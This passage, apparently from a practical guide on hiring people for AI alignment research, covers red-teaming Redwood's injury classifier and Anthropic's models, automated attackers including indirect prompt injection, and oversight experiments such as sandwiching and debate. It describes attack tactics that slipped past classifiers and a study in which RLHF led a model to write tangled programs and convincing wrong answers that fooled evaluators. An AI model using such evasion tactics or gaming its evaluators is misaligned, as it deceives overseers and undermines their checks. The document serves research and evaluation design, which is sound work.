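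In the opening snippet of one session, a character expected to search through more than a hundred bodies, and the classifier gave the snippet a 67 percent chance of containing an injury. After 23 minutes of substitutions and manual edits, the score was 0.2 percent. By then the character was ready to go "tearing around like a hundred mummified rotting bodies" in a fog maze, and it was hard to tell what the sentence meant or who was injured.

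### How much the tool helped

The team then measured how long workers needed to beat each version of the classifier. Each day for two weeks, it randomly assigned each worker a classifier without telling them which one. Workers clocked in and out, and the software clocked them out after five idle minutes. This is a good design for any red-teaming contract, because a count of successful attacks means little without knowing how many hours workers spent. A smaller experiment compared workers with and without the tool.

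| Average time per successful attack | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Classifier trained on all three rounds | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

The tool therefore made workers about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. Redwood had earlier guessed, without careful measurement, that the speed-up was about tenfold. The two figures may describe different tasks, since the researchers thought the tool helped their own search for blatant failures far more than the workers' search for milder ones. But nobody timed the search for blatant failures, so a team planning a similar study should assume the smaller speed-up. The 44-minute figure could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 67 minutes.

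An attack originally took 13 minutes and cost Redwood about $8, or $37 an hour. Redwood never learned how much of this reached the workers, because it had contracted the labeling to a third party.

Redwood compared the $8 with the cost of finding a failure by reading the system's ordinary output. It estimated that an injury got through in about 0.003 percent of cases, so somebody would have to label around 30,000 sentences to find one, for roughly $10,000. The difference shows why a team would pay for attacks when failures are rare. It is much weaker evidence of the tool's value, because a worker without the tool could find a failure in 20 minutes, for about $12 at the same hourly rate.

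### What the attacks didn't fix

Most of the filter's reliability came from a very strict threshold that was in place before adversarial training began, rather than from the attacks. The filter blocked any sentence with more than about a 0.2 percent chance of containing an injury, including a quarter of harmless sentences. Raters thought the sentences that got through were almost as good as unfiltered ones.

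On a test set of 100,033 ordinary snippets with 2,447 injuries, the original classifier and the one trained on all three rounds of attacks each missed two injuries. The training had no measurable effect on this test set.

It did double the time an attack took. That's a modest improvement for a project meant to eliminate failures, since somebody willing to spend $8 on an attack would probably spend $16.

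Ziegler later posted a retrospective, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, under the username dmz (2022). It reports that the classifier had hardly learned from the attacks. Even with an ordinary cutoff of 50 percent, it classified more than 99 percent of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although labelers had found injuries in most rewrites of this kind.

Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, also spent about 40 minutes with the tool and got a sentence past the classifier. In it, a character's "eyes exploded, and he died instantly", but the classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.1 percent.

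The workers' attacks were rarely so blatant. In a typical one, a character struggles to slit somebody's throat, and the final sentence hints that another character did the same thing more easily the day before. Redwood had asked the workers to push the score as low as they could while keeping an injury in the story, and the simplest way to do this is to make the injury hard to notice. The workers followed their instructions, and Redwood wrote in its retrospective that it "can't blame the contractors".

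Many workers also found a simple tactic and kept using it. Redwood updated the classifier only once while it was collecting the tool-assisted rewrites, so a trick that worked one day usually still worked the next. More frequent updates might have trained the classifier to catch the trick and forced the workers to find another.

Even the doubling may overstate the progress. The tool's substitutions produced strange prose, as in the fog maze, and Ziegler's retrospective suggests that the classifier partly learned to flag text that looked like the tool's work. A classifier can do that without getting better at recognizing injuries in normal sentences.

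One reader tried Thomas's example on GPT-3. The model missed the death when simply asked about violence, but noticed it when told to go through the text step by step. Thomas replied that this was unsurprising, because the attack had been built to fool a different model. A dataset of old attacks is therefore a weak test of a new model, and a team that buys attacks will probably need new ones.

### Redwood's mistakes and the providers' mistakes

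Most of the trouble came from Redwood's research design, and hiring more or better workers wouldn't have fixed that. The classifier was small, with about 300 million parameters, and according to the retrospective, it probably couldn't have learned much from roughly 6,000 attacks.

The definition of an injury was also too broad for the final test. Ziegler told Filan that the team should have used a narrow definition of failure for the evaluation and a wider one for training. For example, the test could have counted only sentences that plainly describe a serious injury as failures, while the classifier learned to also reject sentences that hinted at one. A borderline miss would then have fallen within the safety margin instead of counting as a catastrophe.

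A deeper problem was that the classifier could fail just by misunderstanding a story. Redwood had wanted to study something closer to a capable AI that does harm deliberately. A bigger model would have misunderstood fewer stories, but this would have taught the researchers little about alignment.

Before most of the workers had started, the team trained the generator on the beginning of an archive sorted by file name, so its training data included far too many stories about Alex Rider, a fictional teenage spy. The team kept the generator because the workers' labels applied to its sentences, which would have made correcting the problem awkward. Spending an hour checking where the material comes from, before sending out the first batch, can prevent this kind of mistake.

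The clearest fault on the service side was a miscommunication with a vendor that left labelers without the intended "Unsure" option when they labeled the ordinary test set. Redwood then removed the option from the adversarial test set too, to keep the tests consistent. Labelers had to choose yes or no, so many doubtful attacks were recorded as injuries. Redwood could also have caught the error by checking whether any of the first few dozen labels were "Unsure".

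Surge's slow start would have made frequent retraining harder, but the retrospective doesn't attribute the single update to Surge. A Redwood staff member told L Rudolf L and Putz that somebody could do better than Surge, though it would be "not an easy task". The staff member also said that a supplier who understood alignment might misunderstand fewer instructions.

Surge's account fits this division of blame. Surge says its attackers' basic tricks failed, but they experimented until they found some that worked and could then "double down" on related ones. Surge presents this as a success, and by Redwood's instructions it was one. But it left the researchers with thousands of examples covering only a few parts of the problem. A supplier who knew what the data was for might have warned Redwood about the repetition. The researchers could also have discovered it by reading 50 attacks a week.

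Surge says on one of its pages that it returned "tens of thousands" of examples, but Redwood's published datasets contain fewer than 10,000 human-written attacks from all sources combined. Surge may have been counting labels or rejected attempts.

By the time the retrospective appeared, Redwood had ended the project. Changing the task and the models would have meant starting almost from scratch, and the team had moved to simpler problems that a computer could check, because it could learn faster that way than with human workers. This is a discouraging outcome for a provider, because Redwood was fairly happy with the service but stopped needing it.

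### How to write the incentive

The retrospective's main correction is to reward attackers for how egregious a failure is. In Redwood's case, the instructions could have read like this:

1. Get the score below the cutoff. Lowering it any further earns nothing.
2. Make the injury as unmistakable as you can. Two people who can't see the score will read the text, and it counts only if both find the injury obvious.
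3. Write one line describing your tactic. The first example of a new tactic earns a bonus.

The third rule goes beyond Redwood's proposal, but it addresses the repetition. Suppose a buyer pays $8 for each successful attack. A worker who knows a trick can produce another variation in 13 minutes and earn $37 an hour. Finding a new trick might take three hours and earn less than $3 an hour, so the worker has no financial reason to look for one.

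If the buyer instead pays $37 an hour plus $100 for each new tactic, a worker who spends three hours finding one makes about $70 an hour, nearly double what they would make by repeating known tactics. The buyer needs somebody to decide what counts as new, and workers will argue about those decisions. But a researcher who settles the arguments will know which tactics the dataset contains.

Rule 2 should require clear examples rather than gory ones. A broken arm can be as unmistakable as a massacre, and paying for the most extreme material would push workers toward text that harms them, a danger that OpenAI's project with Sama showed.

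Redwood's small classifier might have failed even with these rules, but the team would have found out sooner. Blatant failures would have kept appearing after each update, and nobody could have dismissed them as ambiguous.

### Anthropic's 324 attackers

Redwood gave its workers a narrow target, whereas *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), by Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic, left the target almost entirely open. Workers talked with an AI assistant and tried to get it to say something "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful", choosing their own topics and deciding for themselves what harmful meant. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the worse one. These choices produced the comparison data on harmful requests described earlier.

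The study recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork. They made 38,961 attacks, and roughly 50 people made about 80 percent of them. Anthropic spent at least $60,000 on the workers, or about $1.50 per attack, and estimated that engineering and computing raised the total cost at least tenfold.

Ganguli and colleagues compared ways of making a model safer. Among models trained with RLHF, the larger ones were harder to provoke into giving harmful replies, but size made no clear difference for the other types. The hardest models to provoke wrote 16 replies and showed only the two that a reward model rated least harmful, but they often stayed harmless by dodging the question.

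The attackers rated their own success from 0 to 4 and considered about 35 percent of their attempts successful. To check these ratings, Anthropic had three other workers review each of 1,000 conversations. Agreement was low, with a Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.32 on the five-point scale. When the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure and left out the attacker's own rating, kappa rose to 0.55.

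This is to be expected when nobody has defined success. Models can still be compared, provided the same mixture of people attacks each one. But a reported attack success rate of 35 percent depends as much on the judges as on the model.

Piece rates caused trouble here too. Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations, and they could finish at least two sets an hour. Some reused a template that asked for an insulting word about a group, changing only the group and the word's first letter. Each attempt counted toward their pay, but the researchers learned very little from the later ones.

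The large crowd also missed some kinds of attack. None of the attacks the researchers examined asked the model for harmful computer code, even though it could write some. When Anthropic's own researchers attacked the models informally, they found a successful type of attack that appeared nowhere in the dataset. Redwood's staff had similarly found much worse failures than its workers did, using the same tool.

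Researchers were more successful attackers partly because they understood how the models had been trained, knew which failures would matter and could follow a hunch for an hour without losing money. A buyer can give paid workers some of the same advantages by explaining the purpose of the work and paying for their time.

Some attacks required knowledge that nobody had screened the workers for. If a model gives instructions for making a weapon or a drug, a layperson can see that it should have refused, but can't tell whether the instructions would work. Ganguli and colleagues suggested bringing in organizations that specialize in such subjects.

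### Looking after the attackers

Anthropic consulted people who had managed content moderators before designing the work. The instructions warned attackers about the material and told them to stay within their own tolerance. They could avoid any subject and were encouraged to take breaks.

The researchers considered reviewing other people's conversations riskier than attacking the model, because a reviewer doesn't choose what comes next. They gave this work only to Upwork workers, with whom they had closer contact, and paid them at least $20 an hour with no quota. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it, and they shared a Slack channel with one another and the research staff.

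In an optional survey, reviewers rated from 0 to 4 how strongly the work had made them feel each of ten emotions. "Upset" averaged 0.31 and "attentive" 1.73, and some reviewers wrote that the tasks were fun. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because the 49 responses came from only 15 people, who were answering the organization that paid them, and anyone who disliked the work could have left without filling in the form. Attackers on Mechanical Turk had less support and were still paid piece rates.

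Still, these measures cost little, and most suit a small team. The preview button is an especially good idea because it lets a reviewer decline a single item without explaining why.

### Competitions and automated attackers

Paid red teaming now takes several forms. A managed service can still recruit and train a group of attackers, as Surge did for Redwood, which suits an alignment team with a private model or an unusual definition of failure. Specialist firms offer people who know a field such as computer security or biology. Open competitions let anyone attack a set of models, usually for prizes, which attracts people who wouldn't apply for labeling work. But AI models now write more and more of the attacks.

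Competitions attract a variety of attackers, but their average success rate is nearly useless. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) shows that attackers who adapt to a defense can often get past it. It also notes that competition entrants range from experts to beginners, and that some flood the contest with automated submissions. Suppose 5 experts succeed in 40 percent of their attempts and 95 beginners in 2 percent. If all make the same number of attempts, the average is about 4 percent. An AI attacker with a 20 percent success rate would do about five times as well as the average human entrant, but only half as well as the experts.

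A success rate per attempt also understates how many failures an automated method can find. A program that succeeds once in 200 tries has a lower rate than a person who succeeds once in ten, but it finds more failures if it can make thousands of tries while the person makes 20. For most buyers, the useful comparison is how many different serious failures each method finds for the same money.

Redwood tried to automate its attacks in 2022 and gave up. The researchers trained a language model to write snippets that two classifiers would disagree about. Many of the snippets were harmless text that a classifier had wrongly flagged, and the model kept producing similar ones. It also could not reliably detect whether an injury had occurred. Ziegler argued to Filan that a model able to do this correctly would have made a better filter than the one under attack.

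That objection is weaker today because a large model can judge attacks on a small one, and many failures leave a trace that software can check. For example, if an attacker tries to get an AI agent to send a file to the wrong address, software can check where the file went, so no one has to judge whether the attack worked.

*GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models, including several from the GPT-5 family. One test involved indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as a web page. The researchers took scenarios from a 2025 competition, removed the attacks people had written, and had GPT-Red write new ones. Its attacks succeeded substantially more often than the human ones, and more often than those of GPT-5.5, a general model given the same task.

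In another setup, GPT-Red worked through ten tasks, choosing which to attack next and applying lessons from earlier attempts. Redwood's best workers did much the same, but GPT-Red doesn't get tired or bored.

The result is strong evidence that people are no longer the best choice for writing new attacks in an existing scenario. It's weaker evidence about who is best at coming up with scenarios, because GPT-Red started from ones the competition had supplied. The researchers note that people may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

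Automated attackers can also repeat themselves, for the same reason Redwood's workers did. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes earlier methods for pursuing success in a narrow setting, and proposes an automated search that must also produce varied attacks, cover many types of failure and stay within a fixed number of queries. These requirements would also suit a contract with human red-teamers. The paper also says that manual red teaming can uncover especially valuable failures but explores only a small part of what a model might face and is hard to reproduce.

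People therefore add the most before and after the attacks. Beforehand, they decide what would count as a serious failure and imagine where it might happen. A nurse may know which shortcut a hurried colleague would ask an AI agent to take, and an accountant may know which missing document nobody would question. Afterward, they read the successful attacks and discard those that only fooled the scoring program. Experts are still useful for judging whether dangerous-looking advice would actually work, although an alignment team should test whether a current model can do this before paying experts to do it.

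A small team can find out cheaply whether it needs human attackers in addition to an automated one. It can run the automated attacker until new kinds of failure become rare, then pay three or four skilled people by the hour to spend two days looking for failures the attacker missed, with a bonus for each new kind. At $37 an hour, four people working two eight-hour days would cost about $2,400 before bonuses. If they find nothing new, the team can spend the rest of its budget on better scenarios. If they find a serious failure on the first morning, the automated attacker covered less than its success rate suggested, and the team should hire them for longer.

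## Hiring experts and testing human oversight

The people who attacked Anthropic's models could see when a model gave instructions for making a drug, but not whether the instructions would work. People who supervise AI will have this problem more often as models take on work that few people can check. Researchers in scalable oversight are looking for ways to supervise that work anyway, such as having a second model argue against the first.

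A test of such a method needs supervisors who can't check the answers on their own, and other people who can check them to determine whether the supervisors were right. An alignment team may therefore have to hire both laypeople and specialists for the same experiment. The experiment can fail if the laypeople know enough to check the answers themselves, or if the specialists don't know enough to check them reliably.

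### A sandwiching experiment

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, an experiment on a model whose ability lies between that of laypeople and that of experts. For example, a language model might be trained on more medical research than any doctor could read, along with a lot of outdated and false advice. People without medical training try to get reliable advice out of it without consulting a doctor or a medical book. Once they think they have succeeded, doctors grade the advice. If it is poor, the laypeople try another method. The researchers want a method that works the first time, since doctors won't be able to grade a model that is more capable at medicine than they are.

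In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version with multiple-choice questions, so an answer key could stand in for the experts. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. The others came from QuALITY, a reading test about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes for each.

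Surge AI recruited, trained and paid ten participants, five for each test, at $20 an hour or more. Three of its staff, including Edwin Chen, coauthored the paper. Each participant answered 100 questions while chatting with an Anthropic model and another 100 alone. They saw the correct answer after every question, which helped them learn when to trust the model, but real supervisors wouldn't have this feedback.

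| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, simplest prompt | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, voting by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

For the method to succeed, people using the model had to beat both people alone and the model alone, and they did. On each test, an individual using the model closed nearly 40 percent of the gap between the model's best score and the experts' score.

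These figures leave out two participants. Without help, one scored 84 percent on MMLU and the other 89 percent on the timed stories, and both beat the model. Bowman and colleagues thought they were very good at trivia and speed-reading, and removed them because the design called for non-experts. But removing people after seeing their scores can distort a result. A team recruiting participants through a provider for a study like this should set a maximum score on the screening test as well as a minimum.

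The success may also have come from people using the model's answers where they would otherwise have guessed, without catching any of its mistakes. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 percent of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. That person scores 55 percent alone. If the model is right 60 percent of the time, and the person asks it only about the questions they don't know, the two together score 40 + 0.6 × 60 = 76 percent. Both scores are close to the MMLU results.

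In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the MMLU conversations and found signs of this strategy. Participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so the extra messages may not have caused the errors. But the strategy would stop working once a model knew everything its supervisors knew.

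Recchia and colleagues then chose subjects that few people know, including evidence law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They paid 192 people from Prolific about £18 each for roughly an hour. Each person answered four questions with help from an older OpenAI chatbot that had originally answered three of them correctly. Accuracy rose from 55 percent to 71 percent, but participants would have scored 75 percent by always accepting the chatbot's original answer. They gave the right answer despite the chatbot's original mistake in 72 of 192 cases. In 20 of those, the chatbot had switched to the right answer and given arguments for it.

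Showing people the chatbot's arguments for both answers helped when its original answer was wrong, but didn't clearly raise accuracy overall. The chance of a £6 bonus made no difference. In a second study, participants did their own research online and became more confident in the model's answers, even when the answers were false.

### GPQA and its expert writers

Sandwiching needs questions that specialists can answer but other clever people can't, even with a search engine. GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, is a set of 448 such questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The team hired 61 people through Upwork, most of whom had or were working toward a doctorate in their field.

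A specialist wrote each multiple-choice question and explained the answer. A second specialist in the same field tried it and suggested changes, and the writer revised it. Then a third specialist answered the revised version. Finally, three experts in other fields attempted it with full web access but no AI help.

Writers earned a bonus for every specialist who answered their question correctly and another for every outsider who got it wrong. They therefore earned less for vague questions, which specialists would also get wrong, and for easy ones, which outsiders would get right. The people answering the questions also earned more for correct answers. Pay averaged about $95 an hour, including bonuses.

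Specialists answered 65 percent correctly, or 74 percent excluding mistakes they recognized afterward. The outsiders spent more than half an hour on a typical question and scored 34 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, scored 39 percent, which placed it between the two groups.

By the end of 2025, the best models were scoring above 90 percent on GPQA Diamond, the subset of questions with the most reliable answers. GPQA therefore no longer works for sandwiching a leading model, though it still works with an old or small one. It also shows that a dependable answer key is hard to buy, because even with careful hiring and good pay, the specialists disagreed with the key on about a third of the questions.

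### Debates at New York University

In a debate, two advisers argue for different answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. A research group at New York University tested this with people playing the AI advisers, and changed how it recruited them during the project.

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers from Upwork to argue for right and wrong answers to QuALITY questions. The writers earned about $21 an hour, including a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer. The 194 judges, recruited from Mechanical Turk, had 90 seconds with the story and the arguments, and earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents if they were right. Short quotations from the story made the judges more accurate, but adding the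 arguments didn't.

The group suspected that the two sides needed to answer each other. It therefore hired Upwork writers to produce rebuttals for its follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). This time the judges also came from Upwork. The group tried out 32, kept the best 16 and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. Under the simpler of two bonus schemes, the judges were right 75 percent of the time without arguments and 72 percent with arguments and rebuttals, a difference that could be due to chance.

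For its next study, the group stopped using platforms. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 university employees took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team, and six were the researchers themselves. The group asked participants to work at set times each week so that a debater could reply while the judge was still thinking about the case.

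Judges earned an hourly wage whatever they decided, but competed on a leaderboard with this score:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of extra rounds the judge asked for. A judge who is 90 percent sure of an answer loses 0.15 points if it is right and 3.3 if it is wrong, so overstating confidence is a bad idea. Each extra round subtracts only 0.05 points, so asking for one is worthwhile if it is likely to settle a real doubt.

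Judges were right in 84 percent of debates. When they instead questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, they were right 74 percent of the time. GPT-4 was bad at finding evidence and even worse at lying. When it replaced the human debaters and advisers, judges were right 78 percent of the time with debate and 80 percent with a single adviser, so there was no sign of a benefit from debate.

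The better result may not be due to the skilled debaters, because the group had changed other things as well. The new judges never saw the story, except for passages the debaters quoted. The earlier studies had compared debate with reading alone, while the new one compared it with a single adviser. That comparison was easier to beat, because a dishonest adviser is worse than none. Michael and colleagues also began the single-adviser sessions months after the debates, partly with different people. Still, their error analysis supports paying for skill. In nearly half of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had overlooked evidence that would have helped, and in a third the judge had stopped too early.

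### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model harder to judge. The Upwork evaluators described earlier accepted many more of the model's wrong answers after training. In the programming half of the experiment, ten computer science or electronics students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write tests and run it. They accepted 30 percent of the model's wrong programs before RLHF and 48 percent after.

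The evaluators didn't know which version of the model they were judging, and none saw the same question twice. The students earned $9 for a correct verdict they were certain of and $1 for a wrong one. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain the result. The trained model had learned to write tangled programs that passed the few simple tests people tend to write.

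An obvious objection is that the time limits were too short. Nobody can read a 5,000-word story carefully in three minutes, so the evaluators had to rely on how convincing the model's argument sounded. The limit was the same before and after training, so it can't explain the whole increase, but with half an hour each they might have caught most of the invented evidence. Wen and colleagues reply that much real feedback comes from people who spend about a minute on it. That is a fair reply for ratings from a chatbot's thumbs-up button, but less so for a safety team deciding whether to trust a model.

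A more damaging objection concerns the training. Researchers who wanted to build on the experiment inspected its code and found that it had cut the stories too short for the model to work out the answers to about 87 percent of the questions, according to ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. The reward model never saw the stories at all, so under these conditions the model could only learn to sound right.

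When the researchers supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised the model's accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, and the model no longer gained reward by getting worse. The researchers repeated only one of the three versions of the experiment and didn't hire new evaluators. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the design, though the paper doesn't mention it.

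The human results still show that a model can become much better at fooling experienced readers, but they are now weak evidence that normal RLHF has this effect. The project paid for about 150 hours of human judgment, and a simple check might have made those hours more useful. Before hiring anyone, a researcher should read ten training examples exactly as the model receives them and try to answer the questions.

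### Human judges in 2025 and 2026

AI models soon became good enough at debating to replace the students. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that human judges were more accurate after an AI debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser. But the debates were about fictional stories in which the judges had no stake, while real supervisors have opinions that a clever model could exploit.

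In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19 as the topic because people already disagreed about it. They screened 650 people on Prolific to find 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half with skeptical ones. The judges could question the AI debaters, and each session took about 11 minutes. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63 to 70 percent, while accuracy with a single adviser stayed at about 60 percent.

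Judges with mainstream views gained 15 points compared with having a single adviser, while skeptics gained only 5, which could be chance. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs scored 78.5 percent, higher than the human judges.

The newest experiment is larger, and its results are less favorable to AI judges. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues collected 507 judgments from Prolific participants. They wrote questions about ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants started with a false general belief, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

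Each participant chose between two statements and then, in most conditions, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy spoke three times, for up to 100 words. The participant then chose again. In another condition, a single AI adviser argued for one statement and answered the participant's questions. Some participants who read a debate then discussed it live in small groups with a coordinator for 3 to 10 minutes.

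| What the judges did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned a single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Read a debate | 41% | 58% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 51% | 58% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 52% | 63% after reading, 62% after discussion |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AI models | 50% | 54% after reading, 57% after discussion |
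| Read a debate, then voted by majority | 43% | 63% |
| Read a debate, then voted by confidence | 46% | 65% |

The main result, a rise in accuracy from 41 to 58 percent, is less impressive than it looks, because a debate that confused the judges into guessing would have raised accuracy to about 50 percent. The percentages imply that only about 90 judges were in that condition, too few to show by themselves that 58 percent is better than guessing. The evidence is stronger when Carro and colleagues add the people who read a debate before a group discussion. This combined group of about 200 people was right about 61 percent of the time, which is hard to attribute to luck.

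The researchers tested voting by recombining judgments they already had, so they needed no new participants. If three people judge independently and each is right 61 percent of the time, their majority is right about 66 percent of the time. Weighted voting reached nearly that level. Live discussion was the hardest part to organize and added nothing. A team that wants more accurate verdicts from people like these should buy several separate judgments per question instead of arranging discussions.

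Judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. Those who were at least 75 percent sure after a debate were right 74 percent of the time. A team could accept those verdicts and send the rest to someone better informed.

Debate helped some AI judges and hurt others. GPT-5.2's score rose from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79, though that drop could be due to chance. When the researchers instructed AI judges to hold a true or false belief about the subject, voting and discussion mostly did not help them. A panel of copies of the same model tended to follow its majority whether or not the majority was right.

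Carro and colleagues take this as a reason to keep people involved in oversight. But the AI judge was still far more accurate than people, even after its accuracy fell to 79 percent and theirs rose to 58 percent. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers had balanced the participants so that about half began with a false belief. Even so, a model would have been the better choice for anyone who only wanted correct answers to these questions. The experiment supports the narrower claim that people can learn something from two AI systems that disagree, even about subjects they don't understand.

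### Can expert networks supply what was missing?

In 2022, a researcher who had asked a Surge representative about sandwiching reported that the company had plenty of people with programming experience but no real pool of medical experts. This was a serious gap because medicine was the standard example of a subject for sandwiching. For a small project, Surge offered to check whether any of its existing workers had medical expertise.

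Money from AI labs has largely closed the gap in access to experts. Mercor recruits doctors, and Surge's subsidiary now advertises for specialists in medicine and law. Experts in very narrow specialties are still hard to find. Among five million people, there may be only 100 who know a particular family of viruses, and if one in ten is free and interested, a research team has only ten candidates.

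A label such as "expert" also needs checking. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), participants decided whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. Prolific participants who had described themselves as experts in the English language scored 68.5 percent, compared with 69.0 percent for the other Prolific participants. Local students with training in the subject scored 80.8 percent, although English was their second language. The self-described experts may have thought that "English language" expertise meant speaking it well. An expert network that checks degrees would avoid this misunderstanding, but a degree doesn't guarantee skill at a specific task, so it is better to test candidates on twenty questions from the study they would work on.

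The second shortage was of skilled people's time. OpenAI's staff had complained that they couldn't get very capable workers for a steady number of hours. There is little sign that expert networks have fixed this for small customers. The networks have far more specialists, but much richer clients also compete for those specialists. A team that needs the same six chemists for two months should try to get their names and weekly hours into the contract, and recruit two backups.

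Providers were also used to receiving a batch of tasks and returning labels hours or days later. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) still describes human labels as expensive and "often offline", meaning people produce them separately from the model's training. A live debate doesn't fit this arrangement because a judge who asks a question must wait for two other people to answer.

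AI debaters have removed much of this problem, because a participant can complete a debate with a model at any time, without another person. Live sessions between several people are still hard to schedule. An expert network sells experts' time, so it could in principle put four doctors on a call, but none of the live experiments described here used one. Carro and colleagues recruited their discussion groups from Prolific.

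It is sometimes easier to bring all the participants to one building, which also makes it hard for them to consult a chatbot secretly. For example, in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), participants reviewed 12 court cases each, with or without an AI assistant, in separate rooms. They had ten minutes per case and received a $100 gift card and dinner. However, if time ran out, the software marked any unfinished legal requirement as satisfied, so a slow reviewer would look lenient.

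### Human comparison scores and large panels

Specialists can also do the same tasks as a model under the same conditions, to provide a human score for comparison. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, has paid for many such attempts. For one set of 189 tasks, mostly in software, it collected 563 human attempts that took more than 1,500 hours in total. METR found many of the participants through its staff's professional contacts and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for good performance.

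Long tasks are expensive. In 2024 METR had 61 experts make 71 eight-hour attempts at AI research problems, paying about $1,855 per attempt, or roughly $130,000 in total. An eight-hour run by an AI agent cost about $123.

Pay incentives affect what the score means. If people earn more for finishing quickly, some will give up on problems that look long, and the recorded times will come mostly from those who found a fast solution. If they earn the same however long they take, a few will work slowly. A team should report the bonus rule with the score and count the people who gave up.

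Outsiders also lack the knowledge that comes with a job. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a piece of software's maintainers to fix the same problems. An agent that matches hired experts on unfamiliar code may therefore still be much slower than the person it would replace. Matching people to tasks narrows this gap a little. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the results of scientific experiments, assigned experts to questions from their own subfields.

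Studies of persuasion need ordinary people rather than experts, sometimes in huge numbers. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, including researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, had nearly 77,000 people in the UK talk with 19 AI models about political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

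These studies need many participants because changes of opinion are small and people vary a lot. A common rule for comparing two groups is that each needs about 16 × s² / d² people, where s is the typical spread of their answers and d is the difference the researchers want to detect. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a spread of 25 and one model moves them 2 points more than another, each group needs 16 × 625 / 4 = 2,500 people. A 15-minute study costs a university about $4 per person on Prolific, so both groups together would cost about $20,000. A test of 19 models costs far more, but neither study requires an expert network.

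### What to buy when the model is better than the experts

GPQA's specialists could grade the models of 2023, but when a specialist and a current model disagree on a GPQA question, the specialist is more likely to be wrong. Hiring a more famous specialist helps only for a while. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues examined four oversight games. In that study, every method worked less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

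One solution is to have experts plant errors instead of asking them for the answer. The researchers then know where the errors are, however capable the model is. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts rated teaching videos on their own and then again with scores from an AI system, some of which the researchers had changed by at least two points. The researchers warned the experts that the system could be wrong, but didn't tell them that any scores had been changed. This measures whether experts notice a bad score or just copy it.

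Scores are easy to alter, but writing a convincing mistake into a medical argument requires a doctor. Suppose five doctors plant one serious error in each of 100 model answers. At half an hour per answer, each doctor works ten hours. If the doctors earn $100 an hour and Mercor takes its average share, the team pays about $7,500. The team mixes the altered answers with 100 unaltered ones and gives all 200 to supervisors, half of whom use the new oversight method. The team has to count false alarms as well as errors caught, since a supervisor who rejects everything catches every error. The unaltered answers may also contain mistakes, so a doctor should check any that many supervisors reject.

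Planted errors may be easier to spot than those a capable model would make on purpose. A team can build a harder test from forecasts that have come due, or from experiments whose results came out after the model finished training, so no expert needs to supply the answers. The team pays specialists to find suitable cases and make sure each question is clear, which takes much less skill than answering it.

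Another option is to withhold information from the supervisor, as the NYU debates did with the story. The researchers have the withheld text, so they can check the answer however capable the model is. This suits studies of whether a model hides evidence, but not studies of whether people can follow reasoning that is beyond them.

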